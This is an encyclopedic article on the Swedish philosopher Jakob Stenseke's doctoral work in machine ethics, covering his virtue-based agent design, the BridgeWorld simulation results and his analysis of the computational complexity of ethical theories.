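# Jakob Stenseke's career and work in machine ethics

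## Training, doctorate and present role at Lund University

Jakob Stenseke is a philosopher based in Sweden who works on machine ethics, the study of whether and how machines can have moral capacities. Stenseke received a doctorate in practical philosophy, the branch that includes ethics, from Lund University in 2025. Stenseke's work combines moral philosophy with cognitive science and computer science, and centers on whether a machine could reason or act on some conception of right and wrong and, if so, how to build it and how much computing it would need.

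In his doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) seeks machines that are not only nice for their owners, as a good washing machine is, but "also nice themselves". Being safe, fair or easy to explain is not enough. He deliberately uses "robot" loosely, to include both a box-carrier in a warehouse and a chatbot with no body.

### Why, can and how

Researchers in machine ethics call a machine of this kind an artificial moral agent. Stenseke divides their work into three questions: why anyone should want such machines, whether machines can be moral, and how to build them.

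The case for building moral machines is less obvious than enthusiasts tend to assume. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in 2018 that people disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law and war, even when the decisions turned out well. In 2019, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins rejected every standard reason for building such machines. Stenseke goes through five of those reasons.

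One reason given for building moral machines is that they are inevitable, because machines that take over the work of drivers, teachers and doctors will have to meet the moral standards of those jobs. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally charged place without making moral decisions. A heart monitor, for example, reports to doctors, who make the decisions. Another reason is that moral machines would do less harm, but so would machines that are simply safe. A moral robot might also refuse to help a burglar, but a machine that can refuse bad orders can also refuse good ones. Stenseke gives the example of a breathalyser that stops somebody from driving away from violence.

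Some enthusiasts hope that machines will be morally better than people, free of bias and short-sightedness. That hope assumes that a standard of moral superiority exists and that people can know it. Stenseke also cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry that people who hand their moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. The last reason for building a moral machine is that doing so would teach us about human morality, since a programmer has to spell out what a phrase like "do no harm" takes for granted. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason morally, so a machine built on one would teach us little.

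Stenseke agrees with much of this but continues his work for two reasons. First, the critique seems to be aimed at machines built on ethical theory alone, which leaves room for machines that take in more of what human morality depends on. Second, the debate is circular, because nobody can properly judge whether a moral machine is desirable without a fairly concrete idea of what kind of machine is possible. Stenseke doesn't extend this point to every invention, because some are so dangerous that the idea alone is reason enough to oppose them. Even with that limit, the circularity supports work on theory and prototypes, but it does little to justify putting a moral machine in a hospital, where the heart monitor is still a good objection.

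Whether machines can be moral depends a lot on what "moral" means. Stenseke uses a scale the philosopher James Moor proposed in 2006. The lowest level is "ethical impact agents", machines whose actions have some ethical effect, which covers nearly everything, including a lever that somebody trips over. "Implicit ethical agents" have ethical considerations built into their design, such as a fail-safe. "Explicit ethical agents" have capacities for acting ethically, and most engineers in the field try to build these. "Full ethical agents" have everything that goes with adult human morality, including consciousness and free will.

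Stenseke presents the debate over full ethical agents as a dialogue between a sceptic and a builder. The sceptic begins with John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a person follows English instructions for handling Chinese symbols and produces good answers without understanding Chinese. The builder replies that this fits old rule-based programs, whereas a language model learns the relations between words from an enormous body of text. The sceptic objects that the text only records what humans have experienced, and the builder suggests adding a camera. The sceptic then turns to pain, arguing that we know punching someone is wrong partly because we know what a punch feels like. The builder proposes damage sensors and a learning algorithm that teaches the machine to avoid whatever triggers them.

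Stenseke ends the argument there without naming a winner. By then the builder and the sceptic disagree about what pain is rather than about engineering, so a better sensor won't settle it. The builder thinks pain is whatever plays the role of pain, while the sceptic thinks the feeling itself matters.

Most technical work on the "how" starts from a normative theory, a general account of what makes acts or people good. Consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes, for example by how much well-being they produce. Deontology judges the acts themselves, usually by whether they conform to duties or rules. Virtue ethics starts from character traits, such as courage and fairness, that people develop through practice and experience.

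Engineers can build an ethical theory into a machine "top-down", by writing in principles, or "bottom-up", by letting the machine learn, and many combine the two. Their tools range from formal logic and probability to machine learning. Some researchers model what psychologists and neuroscientists know about moral decisions instead of starting from ethical theory. Stenseke sees no need to pick a single best approach, because a rule can be enough when the consequences are too hard to calculate, but some new situations don't fit any rule.

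### From cognitive science to the defence

In the thesis acknowledgements, Stenseke mentions "recently coming from ventures in cognitive science" but names no earlier degree. Stenseke began the doctoral project in 2020 with the attitude of an engineer. Fed up with philosophical debates that seemed to repeat themselves, Stenseke wanted to learn about moral machines by building one in a robot lab ten metres from the office. Four years later, Stenseke still hadn't reached the lab, because building a moral machine required a blueprint, and the search for one led back to the debates about morality and consciousness.

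The money came from the Wallenberg Foundations through WASP-HS, a research programme on AI in the humanities and social sciences. According to *Robots*, an article in Lund University's staff magazine from the programme's early days, SEK 660 million covered 16 research projects and a graduate school for 70 doctoral students, the first of whom would start in autumn 2020. Christian Balkenius, a professor of cognitive science at Lund, directed the graduate school and led a five-year project on the ethics of autonomous AI systems, with places for two doctoral students. Stenseke probably had one of those places, because he thanks Balkenius in his thesis for "pulling me into this project", and Lund's catalogue lists the thesis under a project with nearly the same name.

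Stenseke thanks four people for supervision: Balkenius, Björn Petersson, Ylva von Gerber and Trond Arild Tjøstheim. Von Gerber belonged to Balkenius's project as well.

The earliest title in Lund University's publication list, *Jakob Stenseke*, is a 2021 article outside machine ethics, "Persistent homology and the shape of evolutionary games". Persistent homology is a method from topology for finding which connected pieces and holes in a data set remain at coarser and coarser scales. Evolutionary games are mathematical models of how strategies spread through a population.

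In June 2022 Stenseke spent about a week in Göttingen with Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher who has long worked on moral machines. Stenseke made contact by emailing "a bunch of universities in Germany", according to *Jakob Stenseke*, a Lund University interview about the visit. The pandemic delayed the trip twice, and the European Union's Erasmus+ scheme paid for it. In the thesis, Stenseke also recalls talking with Thilo Hagendorff, Felix Lindner and Thomas Metzinger on a "German Machine Ethics Trip" that year.

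In January 2023, the site Svensk filosofi published Stenseke's short popular piece in Swedish, *Varför filosofer bör tänka på artificiell intelligens* (2023). The title, which means "Why philosophers should think about artificial intelligence", states its thesis. In spring 2024, Stenseke spent a semester at Monash University in Australia with the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who studies consciousness.

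Stenseke defended his doctoral thesis on 26 April 2025. In Sweden, doctoral students defend their theses in public against an outside examiner, called the opponent. Stenseke's opponent was Vincent C. Müller, a professor at Erlangen-Nürnberg, according to Lund University's *PhD Defence, Jakob Stenseke, How to build nice robots* (2025).

Stenseke is now an affiliated researcher at Lund, according to *People*, the staff list of the university's Cognitive Robotics Lab, where Balkenius and Tjøstheim also work. An older profile page on the site of Lund's philosophy department, *Jakob Stenseke*, lists Stenseke as a doctoral student. There is no record of a post elsewhere.

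### A recipe book in seven papers

The thesis is a compilation of seven papers tied together by a long introduction, the usual form in Scandinavia. One paper deals with the misunderstandings between philosophers and engineers. Two propose an artificial virtuous agent, a machine built on learned character traits, and a fourth criticises the use of normative theories as recipes for machines. The longest is about how much computation moral decisions require. The remaining two concern moral agency. One is a reading of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, and the other presents a theory and was still an unpublished manuscript at the time of the defence. Stenseke lists eight more publications that are not in the thesis, six of them co-authored.

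To show why so many disciplines are needed, Stenseke imagines a biologist, a psychologist and a sociologist who each explain what morality is. The biologist talks about the evolution of cooperation, the psychologist about emotion, learning and reflection, and the sociologist about institutions and power. Stenseke thinks it would be a mistake to treat these accounts as layers, with biology at the bottom and society on top, and then build a moral robot from the lowest ones, because influence runs in both directions. Evolution shaped the feelings that hold societies together, but a harsh upbringing can also stunt a child's empathy, and social stress can alter which genes are active.

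Stenseke warns early in the thesis that its seven papers don't form a single argument, and calls it "a recipe book". The papers don't entirely agree with one another. A commentator on a draft noticed "something of a plot twist" after the third paper, where optimism about getting to the robot lab gives way to doubt. Stenseke accepts the description and grants that some points in the later papers could serve as criticisms of the earlier ones.

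Two general positions still hold despite the twist. The practical one is that engineers should develop moral machines from the bottom up, paying close attention to the human practices in which the machines will work. The theoretical one is that thinking about morality as computation can teach us about morality. This second position directly answers van Wynsberghe and Robbins, and it is easier to defend because it could be true even if nobody builds a moral machine worth having.

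### Philosophers and engineers

Stenseke felt a tension between building moral machines and questioning them throughout the doctorate, and this led to the first paper of the thesis. *Interdisciplinary Confusion and Resolution in the Context of Moral Machines* (Stenseke, 2022) divides machine ethics into two approaches. Philosophers ask what computer systems ought to do and which ones ought to exist, while engineers ask what kind of morality they can implement in a computer system. When the two groups work separately, philosophers speculate about machines that nobody can build, and computer scientists reduce a moral problem to an optimisation problem and claim to have solved it.

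Philosophers and AI developers often use the word "autonomy" differently. For a philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, an autonomous being gives itself the moral law, and many philosophers think moral responsibility requires this sort of autonomy. In AI development, an autonomous system performs a task without human supervision. So an engineer who calls a robot autonomous and a philosopher who objects that no robot is autonomous may agree on the facts. "Rationality" is similarly ambiguous. In economics and game theory, a rational agent maximises its own utility, while a philosopher may mean something much closer to moral reflection.

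Computer scientists and philosophers also want different things from research, so clearer definitions alone wouldn't resolve their differences. A typical result in computer science is a working system with experiments that show what it can do, while a philosopher wants a conclusion about what people should do. Stenseke observes that researchers' aims can also influence their beliefs. Someone who sets out to build an ethical machine has to assume that one is possible, and may adopt a computational theory of the mind because it suits the project, whether or not it is the most convincing theory.

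Having philosophers and engineers work together is not enough either. Stenseke borrows the term "disciplinary capture" from the philosopher Evelyn Brister for joint projects in which one discipline's standards push out the other's. When engineers dominate, they reduce rich moral concepts to whatever a program can count, and the philosopher may add only a few reflections on consequences to a machine whose purpose nobody has justified. Stenseke cites a survey by Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues in which 28 of 50 implementations used deontology, consequentialism or both, and attributes this to convenience. Duties resemble the "if this, then do that" rules of ordinary software, and utility resembles the reward that a learning algorithm maximises. This is plausible, but the two theories are also among the best known in ethics, which could explain part of the figure.

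If philosophers capture the field, they may insist on concepts that no one can turn into code, or rule that a machine can't be moral because it lacks some property that can't be computed, which Stenseke calls "moral gatekeeping". At worst, politicians might ban a line of research because of arguments that ignore how the technology works.

The remedy has two parts. The general part is that each side should accept constraints from the other, so that what a machine ought to be like depends on what is feasible, and whether to build a feasible machine depends on moral argument. The more concrete part adapts a tool from the philosophers of science Sophie van Baalen and Mieke Boon, who observed that experts hardly notice how their own training shapes how they produce knowledge. Stenseke lists ten topics on which collaborators can state their assumptions. Three are the loaded concepts of consciousness,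 autonomy and rationality, and two are normative ethics and metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are. Two more are how to put ethics into a machine and which technology to use. The last three are the aim of the research, its justification, and whether the machine under discussion is feasible now or only conceivable in the long run.

The list would help with "autonomy" because each collaborator would write down which kind of autonomy morality requires, and they would see any mismatch before anyone had built or condemned a machine. Answering the feasibility question would likewise show when a philosopher and an engineer are talking about machines fifty years apart. But Stenseke describes no trial of the list with a research team, so the case for it depends on the diagnosis being right. Some disputes in machine ethics also aren't misunderstandings. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could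 fill in all ten topics alongside a team of robot builders, understand every answer, and still think that a safe machine is enough. Stenseke doesn't expect the list to end such disputes, and he counts some of the disagreement between disciplines as a benefit.

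## Building artificial virtue, 2021 to 2023

Researchers recommended virtue ethics for moral machines for about twenty years before anyone programmed much of it. In *Artificial virtuous agents*, Stenseke (2021) proposed a design for a machine that acts from learned character traits. A year later, he tested a simpler version in a simulated world.

### Why virtue was attractive but hard to program

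A courageous person pulls somebody out of a river because they are courageous, without consulting a rule or adding up the outcomes. Character includes habits and feelings as well as reasoning. Engineers who program machines only to follow rules or maximize utility leave most of that out, and Stenseke complains that such machines have "no moral character to speak of".

Virtue ethicists also stress experience. A child may mean as well as an adult and still not know how to help. The child lacks what Aristotle called phronesis, or practical wisdom, and the philosopher Julia Annas compares acquiring it to learning the piano. Learning from experience suits neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Training changes the strength of the connections, so a network can pick up patterns from examples without being given a general rule.

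Virtue also depends on what an agent can do. Nobody can rescue a drowning person by swimming out to them without knowing how to swim, and a self-driving car with faulty brakes will crash however good its ethics software is. For Plato and Aristotle, a virtue is a quality that helps a thing do its job well, as sharpness does for a knife. A companion robot in elderly care and a self-driving car would therefore need different virtues, and an all-purpose ethics module would suit neither.

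The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues found that most systems were based on duties or consequences, and that none mainly used virtue ethics. One reason is that words like "courage" and "fairness" describe and praise at the same time, and people apply them by drawing on their own lives and on guesses about what others believe and want. Another is that "do what a virtuous person would do" gives a programmer very little guidance. Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading virtue ethicist, derives rules from the virtues and vices, such as "do what is courageous", but a machine would still have to recognise courage. Stenseke thinks it is a mistake to look for a decision procedure, because a good lifeguard doesn't work through one before diving in.

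Some critics go further and call virtue ethics impossible to compute, because machines follow rules and virtuous people don't. Stenseke replies that a single brain cell also follows a simple rule, either firing or not, yet about 86 billion of them make up a brain that can act virtuously. This defeats the argument for impossibility, but it gives no reason to expect virtue from any particular artificial network.

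### How the design works

Stenseke models what virtues do instead of trying to reproduce human virtue in full. He takes this approach, called moral functionalism, from Don Howard and Ioan Muntean, who treat virtues as dispositions. On this view, courage is whatever takes dangerous situations as input, produces suitable actions and improves with practice, so a machine can have it without feeling brave. Howard and Muntean hoped to evolve populations of neural networks until virtuous ones appeared. Stenseke objects that this leaves so much open that the search would need infinite computing power, so he fixes the overall layout by hand and lets the machine learn the rest.

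In the simplest case, a virtue is a perceptron, a single artificial neuron. It multiplies an input *x* by a weight *w*, adds a constant *b*, and triggers an action if *wx* + *b* is greater than zero. Training changes the weight. A courage weight at one extreme makes the machine act cowardly and one at the other makes it act recklessly, so the machine has to find a weight between them, which Aristotelians call the golden mean. If the machine can do more than two things, a larger network replaces the single neuron.

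The machine also needs a way to tell which direction is better. Several earlier researchers wanted machines to imitate moral exemplars, but people disagree about who the exemplars are, and it is circular to define virtues as the traits of virtuous people. Stenseke uses eudaimonia, Aristotle's term for flourishing. The designer gives the agent an "e-type", the goal or value it strives for, and the agent keeps track of its "e-value", the amount it has achieved. A virtue is then a trait that helps raise the e-value. The designer sets the values top-down, and the agent learns bottom-up how to act on them.

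Suppose a robot lifeguard has an e-type of gaining praise and avoiding blame, and a swimmer calls for help. An input network classifies the scene as one requiring courage and passes it to the courage network, which weighs the risk and chooses between swimming out and staying put. After the robot acts, an outcome network classifies the reactions on the beach as praise or blame, and the reward system raises or lowers the e-value. The learning system then makes the courage network more likely to repeat a praised action in a similar situation, or less likely to repeat a blamed one. A very bad result can also send a correction to the input network, which may have picked the wrong virtue.

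If the people on the beach cheer every rescue, including the foolish ones, the robot will learn to be reckless, and nothing else in the loop will correct it.

Virtues can also conflict, as when it would be compassionate to stay silent but honest to tell a painful truth. Stenseke suggests acting on the stronger virtue, ranking the virtues in advance, or training the input network to send each case to the right one. He doesn't regard the problem as serious. That seems hasty, because comparing two weights determines what the machine will do but not whether the action is wise, and practical wisdom is supposed to supply that judgement.

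Machines can still have a kind of exemplar. One agent takes another as its exemplar if both have the same e-type and the other has a higher e-value, and it can then copy the other's virtues. Stenseke notes that a high e-value might be due to luck, and suggests requiring an e-value too high for luck to explain.

He is more cautious about letting a machine revise its e-type. People sometimes change their idea of a good life, and he imagines a woman, Ewa, who stops chasing fame and fortune after a wise elder persuades her she is neglecting love and friendship. But it is puzzling how anyone can use their present values to judge that other values are better, and a machine that tried might drift away from human values altogether.

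William Bauer argued in 2020 that a utilitarian machine with good rules could do everything a virtuous one could. He added that it would avoid the vague notion of virtue, and that engineers could give it widely accepted rules such as human rights. Stenseke replies that character matters most where simple rules don't apply, that his design gives "virtue" a definite function, and that an e-type can include widely accepted values if somebody can formalise them.

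A related objection is that the design is consequentialism with an extra layer, since the machine learns from outcomes. Stenseke grants that a form of consequentialism drives the learning but insists that character produces the action. This does change how the machine works, because the lifeguard doesn't compare outcomes before it dives. The ethical difference is smaller, because a consequentialist could agree that good traits are the ones that tend to increase something good.

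### BridgeWorld

In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi‑agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) tested the idea on the tragedy of the commons, a cooperation problem that the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. In Hardin's example, herders share a pasture. Each gains by adding another animal, but the harm from overgrazing falls on everyone, so they keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

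Stenseke's simulated world, BridgeWorld, has four outer islands and a central island where 100 agents live. Food grows on one outer island at a time, and its location changes every four days. Each day, every agent crosses a bridge, collects 1.25 units of food if it has gone to the right island, returns home and eats one unit. An agent with less than one unit at mealtime starves. On each outward crossing, an agent has a one-in-ten chance of falling into the water.

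Agents can ask each other for three things:

- **Directions.** An agent that doesn't know where the food is can ask another, which either tells the truth or lies.
- **Rescue.** An agent in the water can call to the others that crossed the same bridge that day, and each in turn tries to help or ignores the call.
- **Food.** A hungry agent can beg from another, which gives or refuses.

Helping never benefits the helper directly, but any agent may need help later, so everybody suffers in a selfish population. This only loosely resembles Hardin's pasture, because help can run short but the agents don't use up a shared resource.

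Each agent has three virtues (honesty, generosity and courage), each represented by a number between −1 and +1. An agent with honesty above zero tells the truth if it knows the answer, and one with generosity above zero gives food. For courage, the simulation draws a random "stream level" between −1 and +1 for each fallen agent, and another agent attempts a rescue if its courage is higher than that level. The simulation then draws a second random number in the same range. Both agents survive if this number is above the stream level and drown if it is below.

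These rules determine how much courage is best. If all values are equally likely, a rescue at stream level *s* fails with probability (1 + *s*)/2. A failure kills two agents, so an attempt leads to 1 + *s* deaths on average, while ignoring the call leads to one. Rescues therefore save lives overall only when *s* is below zero, and a population does best if everyone's courage is exactly zero, halfway between cowardice and recklessness. Because its rules make the golden mean optimal, BridgeWorld is a reasonable place to test whether agents can learn a mean, but it is not evidence that real courage works this way.

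Agents learn each time they respond to a request. If the response raises the agent's e-value, the learning rule pushes the relevant virtue further in the direction it already leans, and if the response lowers it, the rule pushes the virtue the other way. The population also evolves, with a newborn replacing each agent that dies. The newborn has a 5% chance of getting random virtues and otherwise inherits the average virtues of two randomly selected parents.

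Stenseke compared three e-types. Selfish agents gain e-value by ignoring calls and beggars, and lose it by helping. Praise-and-blame agents gain e-value when others praise them for honesty, rescues and generosity, and lose it when others blame them for the opposite. The third e-type combines selfish and selfless aims. He tested each e-type with and without agents copying exemplars, and added a baseline population that evolved but didn't learn. Each of the seven conditions had ten runs of 1,000 days.

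| Condition | Mean death rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution only | 2.452 | 0.508 |
| Selfish | 3.037 | 0.257 |
| Selfish, with exemplars | 4.076 | 0.913 |
| Praise and blame | 2.218 | 0.042 |
| Praise and blame, with exemplars | 2.286 | 0.075 |
| Hybrid | 1.843 | 0.033 |
| Hybrid, with exemplars | 1.803 | 0.026 |

The death rate is probably deaths per day divided by five, the scale Stenseke uses in his graphs. About ten agents fall in each day, and selfish agents learn not to rescue them, so a rate of 3.037 makes sense only if it means about 15 deaths a day.

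The hybrid agents did best, with about a quarter fewer deaths than the baseline. With praise and blame, the death rate was only about 10% below the baseline, which varied so much from run to run that the difference could be chance. Stenseke explains that praise encourages reckless rescues and excessive giving in a harsh world. In the baseline population, the most self-sacrificing agents tended to die before they could reproduce, and in one run average courage ended at −0.45. Exemplars helped the hybrid population slightly but made the selfish one much worse, presumably because agents copied those that were best at acting selfishly.

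The agents learned, but what they learned depended on the reward, and the same design produced both a fairly helpful population and a deadly one. Stenseke concedes that the selfish agents become "virtuous" only in the sense of getting better at selfishness. The design provides no way to distinguish virtue from well-practised vice, so the designer has to do that by choosing the e-type.

The simulation also leaves out much of the 2021 design. Each virtue is one number instead of a network, and each kind of request always goes to the same virtue, so the agents never have to work out what a situation calls for and their virtues never conflict. Stenseke acknowledges this, and he also questions whether every virtue is a mean between extremes and whether moral goods can be turned into numbers. In each run, all the agents had the same e-type, so the experiment doesn't show whether hybrid agents could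 survive among selfish ones that exploit them. He also didn't include agents that follow fixed rules or calculate consequences, so the results can't show that virtue ethics works better than its rivals.

In the thesis, Stenseke recalls learning from this project that seemingly minor technical details can decide whether a system works or fails entirely, yet the paper gives results for only one setting of each parameter. One published formula also seems to be reversed. According to the text, selfish agents beg more, but in the formula begging increases with generosity.

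The death rate is also a narrow measure of morality. Stenseke points out that it leaves out equality, freedom, respect and justice, and that people would have to judge whether a machine is polite. He once hoped to develop moral benchmarks, standard tests for comparing machines, but he writes in the thesis that he came to doubt that morality can be measured the way image recognition can.

As a next step, Stenseke proposed studying virtues in simpler games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, to find out which virtues survive evolution. Other researchers have also built virtue-based systems, and the thesis lists a 2023 paper by Ajay Vishwanath and colleagues as an example. Vishwanath, of the University of Agder in Norway, had commented on the BridgeWorld manuscript.

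### Second thoughts about normative theory

Stenseke's 2022 conference paper, *The use and abuse of normative ethics for moral machines*, criticises the use of normative theories as blueprints for machines. Stenseke's summary in the thesis argues that these theories are useful to people because people already have many other abilities. They can test a principle against their judgements about particular cases and revise either. They can imagine alternatives, understand what others believe and want, and act on their own understanding, free from others' control. They can give more weight to outcomes in one case and to duties in another. They also have the mental abilities that each theory relies on, such as causal reasoning for consequentialism and learning for virtue ethics.

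Machines lack these abilities, so a theory that guides people well may be a poor basis for designing a machine. Stenseke therefore wants engineers to start with a human practice, such as medicine or elderly care, identify its norms and the abilities it requires, and build a machine only if it can meet both. Normative theory can still help, as long as it serves the practice.

This counts against the virtue papers, though not equally on every point. The artificial virtuous agent learns, so it has a basic form of the ability virtue ethics needs most. But it can't reflect on its own values, because the designer chooses its e-type. Both virtue papers say the best machine would combine virtue ethics with rules and attention to consequences, but the BridgeWorld agents can't weigh these against one another. The 2021 paper had already acknowledged that human-like reason, autonomy and consciousness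 were out of reach, and proposed simpler functional substitutes. The later paper casts doubt on whether such substitutes are enough to justify using the theory at all.

The thesis illustrates a similar point with a story about AristoMatic, a robot that learns virtues. The robot tries to become courageous by copying a group of thrill-seekers. It then runs into a burning building without proper equipment and gets in the firefighters' way. An upgrade helps, but the robot still has trouble turning abstract virtues into concrete actions.

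In the footnote where he accepts the "plot twist", Stenseke names the conference paper and the later manuscript on moral agency as the main sources of objections to his earlier work, and asks readers for "a generosity of interpretation". Elsewhere in the thesis he defends the virtue papers more directly, saying that they offer a "generic and adaptable blueprint" rather than a recipe for artificial humans. Since virtue ethics ties virtues to function, the practice a machine is used in can determine which virtues it needs.

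The defence is stronger for the design than for the experiment. The 2021 paper says that a care robot and a car need different virtues, and it deliberately leaves the content of eudaimonia open. BridgeWorld, however, starts from theory. Stenseke took three familiar virtues and built a world in which each had a use, whereas he now recommends starting with a setting such as a care home and finding out which virtues its staff need.

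## How much computing moral decisions take, 2022 to 2024

While working on artificial virtue, Stenseke began to study how much computing a moral decision takes. The agents in BridgeWorld decide instantly, but a real machine takes time to decide, and a self-driving ambulance has little time.

In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022), Stenseke and Balkenius ran three simple algorithms in a simulated world and counted the steps each needed. The world had ten situations, each with several possible actions. Every action had a fixed value, a random whole number between −40 and +40, which the machine could learn only by trying the action.

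Two of the algorithms are purely consequentialist. ConsExplore tries every action in a situation, then compares all the recorded values whenever that situation comes up again. ConsExploit saves time by repeating the first action it finds with a positive value. ConsExploreDeo adds some deontology. It explores like ConsExplore until it finds the best action, then stores a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" and follows it from then on.

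Over 300 decisions, ConsExploit was much faster than ConsExplore but chose actions that were only good enough. ConsExploreDeo eventually chose the same best actions as ConsExplore, using a twentieth of the computing.

Stenseke and Balkenius conclude that rules can reduce the computation needed for moral decisions. The experiment supports this, but the reduction comes more from memory than from deontology. Nothing in the simulated world changes, so ConsExplore gains nothing by comparing the same values again, and a consequentialist machine that stored its last answer would be just as fast. A stored rule can also become wrong as soon as the world changes. Both ConsExplore and ConsExploreDeo have to try every action once, which is reasonable only if none of them is disastrous.

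Stenseke and Balkenius concede that in a real machine, sensors and training may matter far more than the time spent on the moral decision. They also point out that earlier studies conflict. A 2005 study found that consequentialism and deontology both need exponential time in the worst case, but Felix Lindner and colleagues found in 2020 that some duty-based checks on a plan are fast and utilitarian ones are very slow. Stenseke and Balkenius proposed a new field, "moral tractability", to resolve the conflict.

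### The salad bar

Stenseke released a preprint of a much longer paper in February 2023, and a journal published the final version, *On the computational complexity of ethics*, in March 2024. In a May 2023 talk, announced in Chalmers' *AI Ethics with Jakob Stenseke* (2023), he proposed to start "from the other end", with what computers can and can't do, whereas philosophers usually ask whether a machine could have human capacities such as autonomy or consciousness.

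Computational complexity is how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. Stenseke introduces it with the example of a salad bar. Suppose you can rate each ingredient from −10 to +10. A quick way to make a decent salad is to take everything with a positive rating. This takes twice as long with twice as many ingredients. But you may end up with sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple, because two delicious ingredients can taste terrible together.

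To be sure of choosing the best salad at a salad bar, you have to imagine every possible combination of ingredients. One ingredient gives one salad, two give three, three give seven, and *n* give 2ⁿ − 1. A bar with 30 ingredients therefore offers 1,073,741,823 salads, and imagining them all at one a second would take about 34 years.

Even at a billion salads a second, imagining every combination of 50 ingredients would take 13 days. For 60 ingredients, both the preprint and the journal version give 37 billion years, but that is the time at one salad a second. At a billion a second, it would take about 37 years. The error doesn't weaken the argument, because every ten extra ingredients multiply the time by about a thousand, and a salad bar with 90 would take about 39 billion years.

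Choosing among combinations of moral actions works the same way. To separate the difficulty of choosing from the difficulty of predicting, Stenseke gives a consequentialist machine an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly reports how good the result of any plan would be. If the machine can perform only one action, it needs one question per available action. If it can perform up to two, the number of questions grows with the square of the number of available actions. If it can combine any number of n actions, it has to ask about all 2ⁿ − 1 possible plans, because the value of a plan, like the taste of a salad, needn't be the sum of its parts.

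Suppose a rescue robot at a car crash can give first aid, call an ambulance, move the injured person or put out a fire. It has 15 combinations of actions to consider, or 64 plans if their order matters. With ten possible actions, it would have 1,023 combinations, or nearly 9.9 million ordered plans.

### Which problems are too hard, and what the problem is

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. An algorithm that takes *n*² steps needs four times as many when the input doubles, whereas one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs twice as many when the input grows by a single item.

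Some problems, such as sudoku, seem much harder to solve than to check. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and the class NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would also give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, and if they are right, no NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time.

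Undecidable problems are harder, because no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop.

Before applying this to ethics, Stenseke has to define the problem, using three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level is the problem, the algorithmic level is the procedure for solving it, and the implementation level is the hardware that runs the procedure. In the salad bar example, the problem is to find the tastiest salad, one procedure is to imagine every salad, and the hardware is a brain.

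A normative theory could belong to either of the top two levels. If the problem is "do what is moral", then utilitarianism is a procedure for solving it, but that problem is hard to state precisely enough to analyse. Stenseke therefore defines each problem in terms of a particular theory. For a consequentialist, for example, the problem is to find the plan with the best outcome. This way he doesn't have to decide which theory is right or which algorithm a machine should use. He also argues that a machine must at least solve these narrow problems, because it can't follow utilitarianism in general if it can't apply it to a particular case.

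This makes the analysis possible, but the results depend on reading each theory as a set of instructions. Stenseke notes that Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard for judging actions, not as a strict procedure for choosing them. A consequentialist who shares this view can accept every result in the paper and still say that the best action is the right one, even if nobody can work out which it is.

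### Predicting, following rules and learning

Without an oracle, a consequentialist machine has to predict outcomes itself. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability that depends on its causes. Stenseke draws one with eight yes-or-no variables. Its arrows lead from stressed staff, rain and a public holiday to a runaway trolley, and from the trolley to the people it might hit.

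Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation in such networks is NP-hard if they can have any shape, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard too. But if each event has a single cause, so that the network forms a chain, a machine can calculate the probabilities in polynomial time. Engineers can therefore keep a machine fast by giving it a simpler network, but they risk leaving out an important cause.

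Rules seem to need less computing. A machine with a stored response to every situation could act at once, but somebody would have to work out the responses beforehand, and the machine would have to recognise each situation. Stenseke uses the Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you", to show what happens when a machine must also justify its actions. The simplest version checks each action against the machine's own preferences. This is quick, but Kant objected that a judge who followed such a rule couldn't send anyone to prison, because the judge wouldn't want to be imprisoned.

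A better version checks everyone's preferences. With two actions and eight billion people who have five preferences each, it makes 80 billion checks, which take 80 seconds at a billion checks a second. The number of checks grows only in proportion to the population, so the problem is tractable, and the main obstacle is finding out what people want.

Some engineers write rules in deontic logic, a formal language for obligation and permission. The more such a logic can express, the harder it tends to be for a machine to compute with. For one deontic logic that represents what agents bring about, no algorithm can determine for every statement whether it can be true. Guido Governatori and colleagues built a tractable deontic logic in 2013, but it can express only quite simple obligations and permissions.

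Stenseke concludes that there is no general answer to whether deontology needs less computing than its rivals. Many researchers had assumed that it does, but he concludes that this is often false, because a rule that is quick to follow may have taken a lot of work to find. ConsExploreDeo, for example, had to explore every action before its rules could save any time.

Limited computing resources can even make agents behave better. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. When selfish players repeat the game a known number of times, they have a reason to betray each other in the last round, and therefore in the one before, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can become stable if the players have too little memory to count the rounds.

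Virtue ethics is the hardest of the three theories to analyse, because it draws on so much of human life. Stenseke therefore examines only the part that any virtuous agent needs, the ability to learn. Suppose a machine learns to recognise courageous acts from labelled examples, and that it chooses among |*H*| candidate definitions of courage, one of which is correct. The number of examples it needs is roughly

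*n* = (1/ε) ln(|*H*|/δ)

where ε is the error rate we are willing to accept and δ is the risk of ending up with a higher one. With a million candidates, a 5% error rate and a 1% risk, about 370 examples are enough. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 14.

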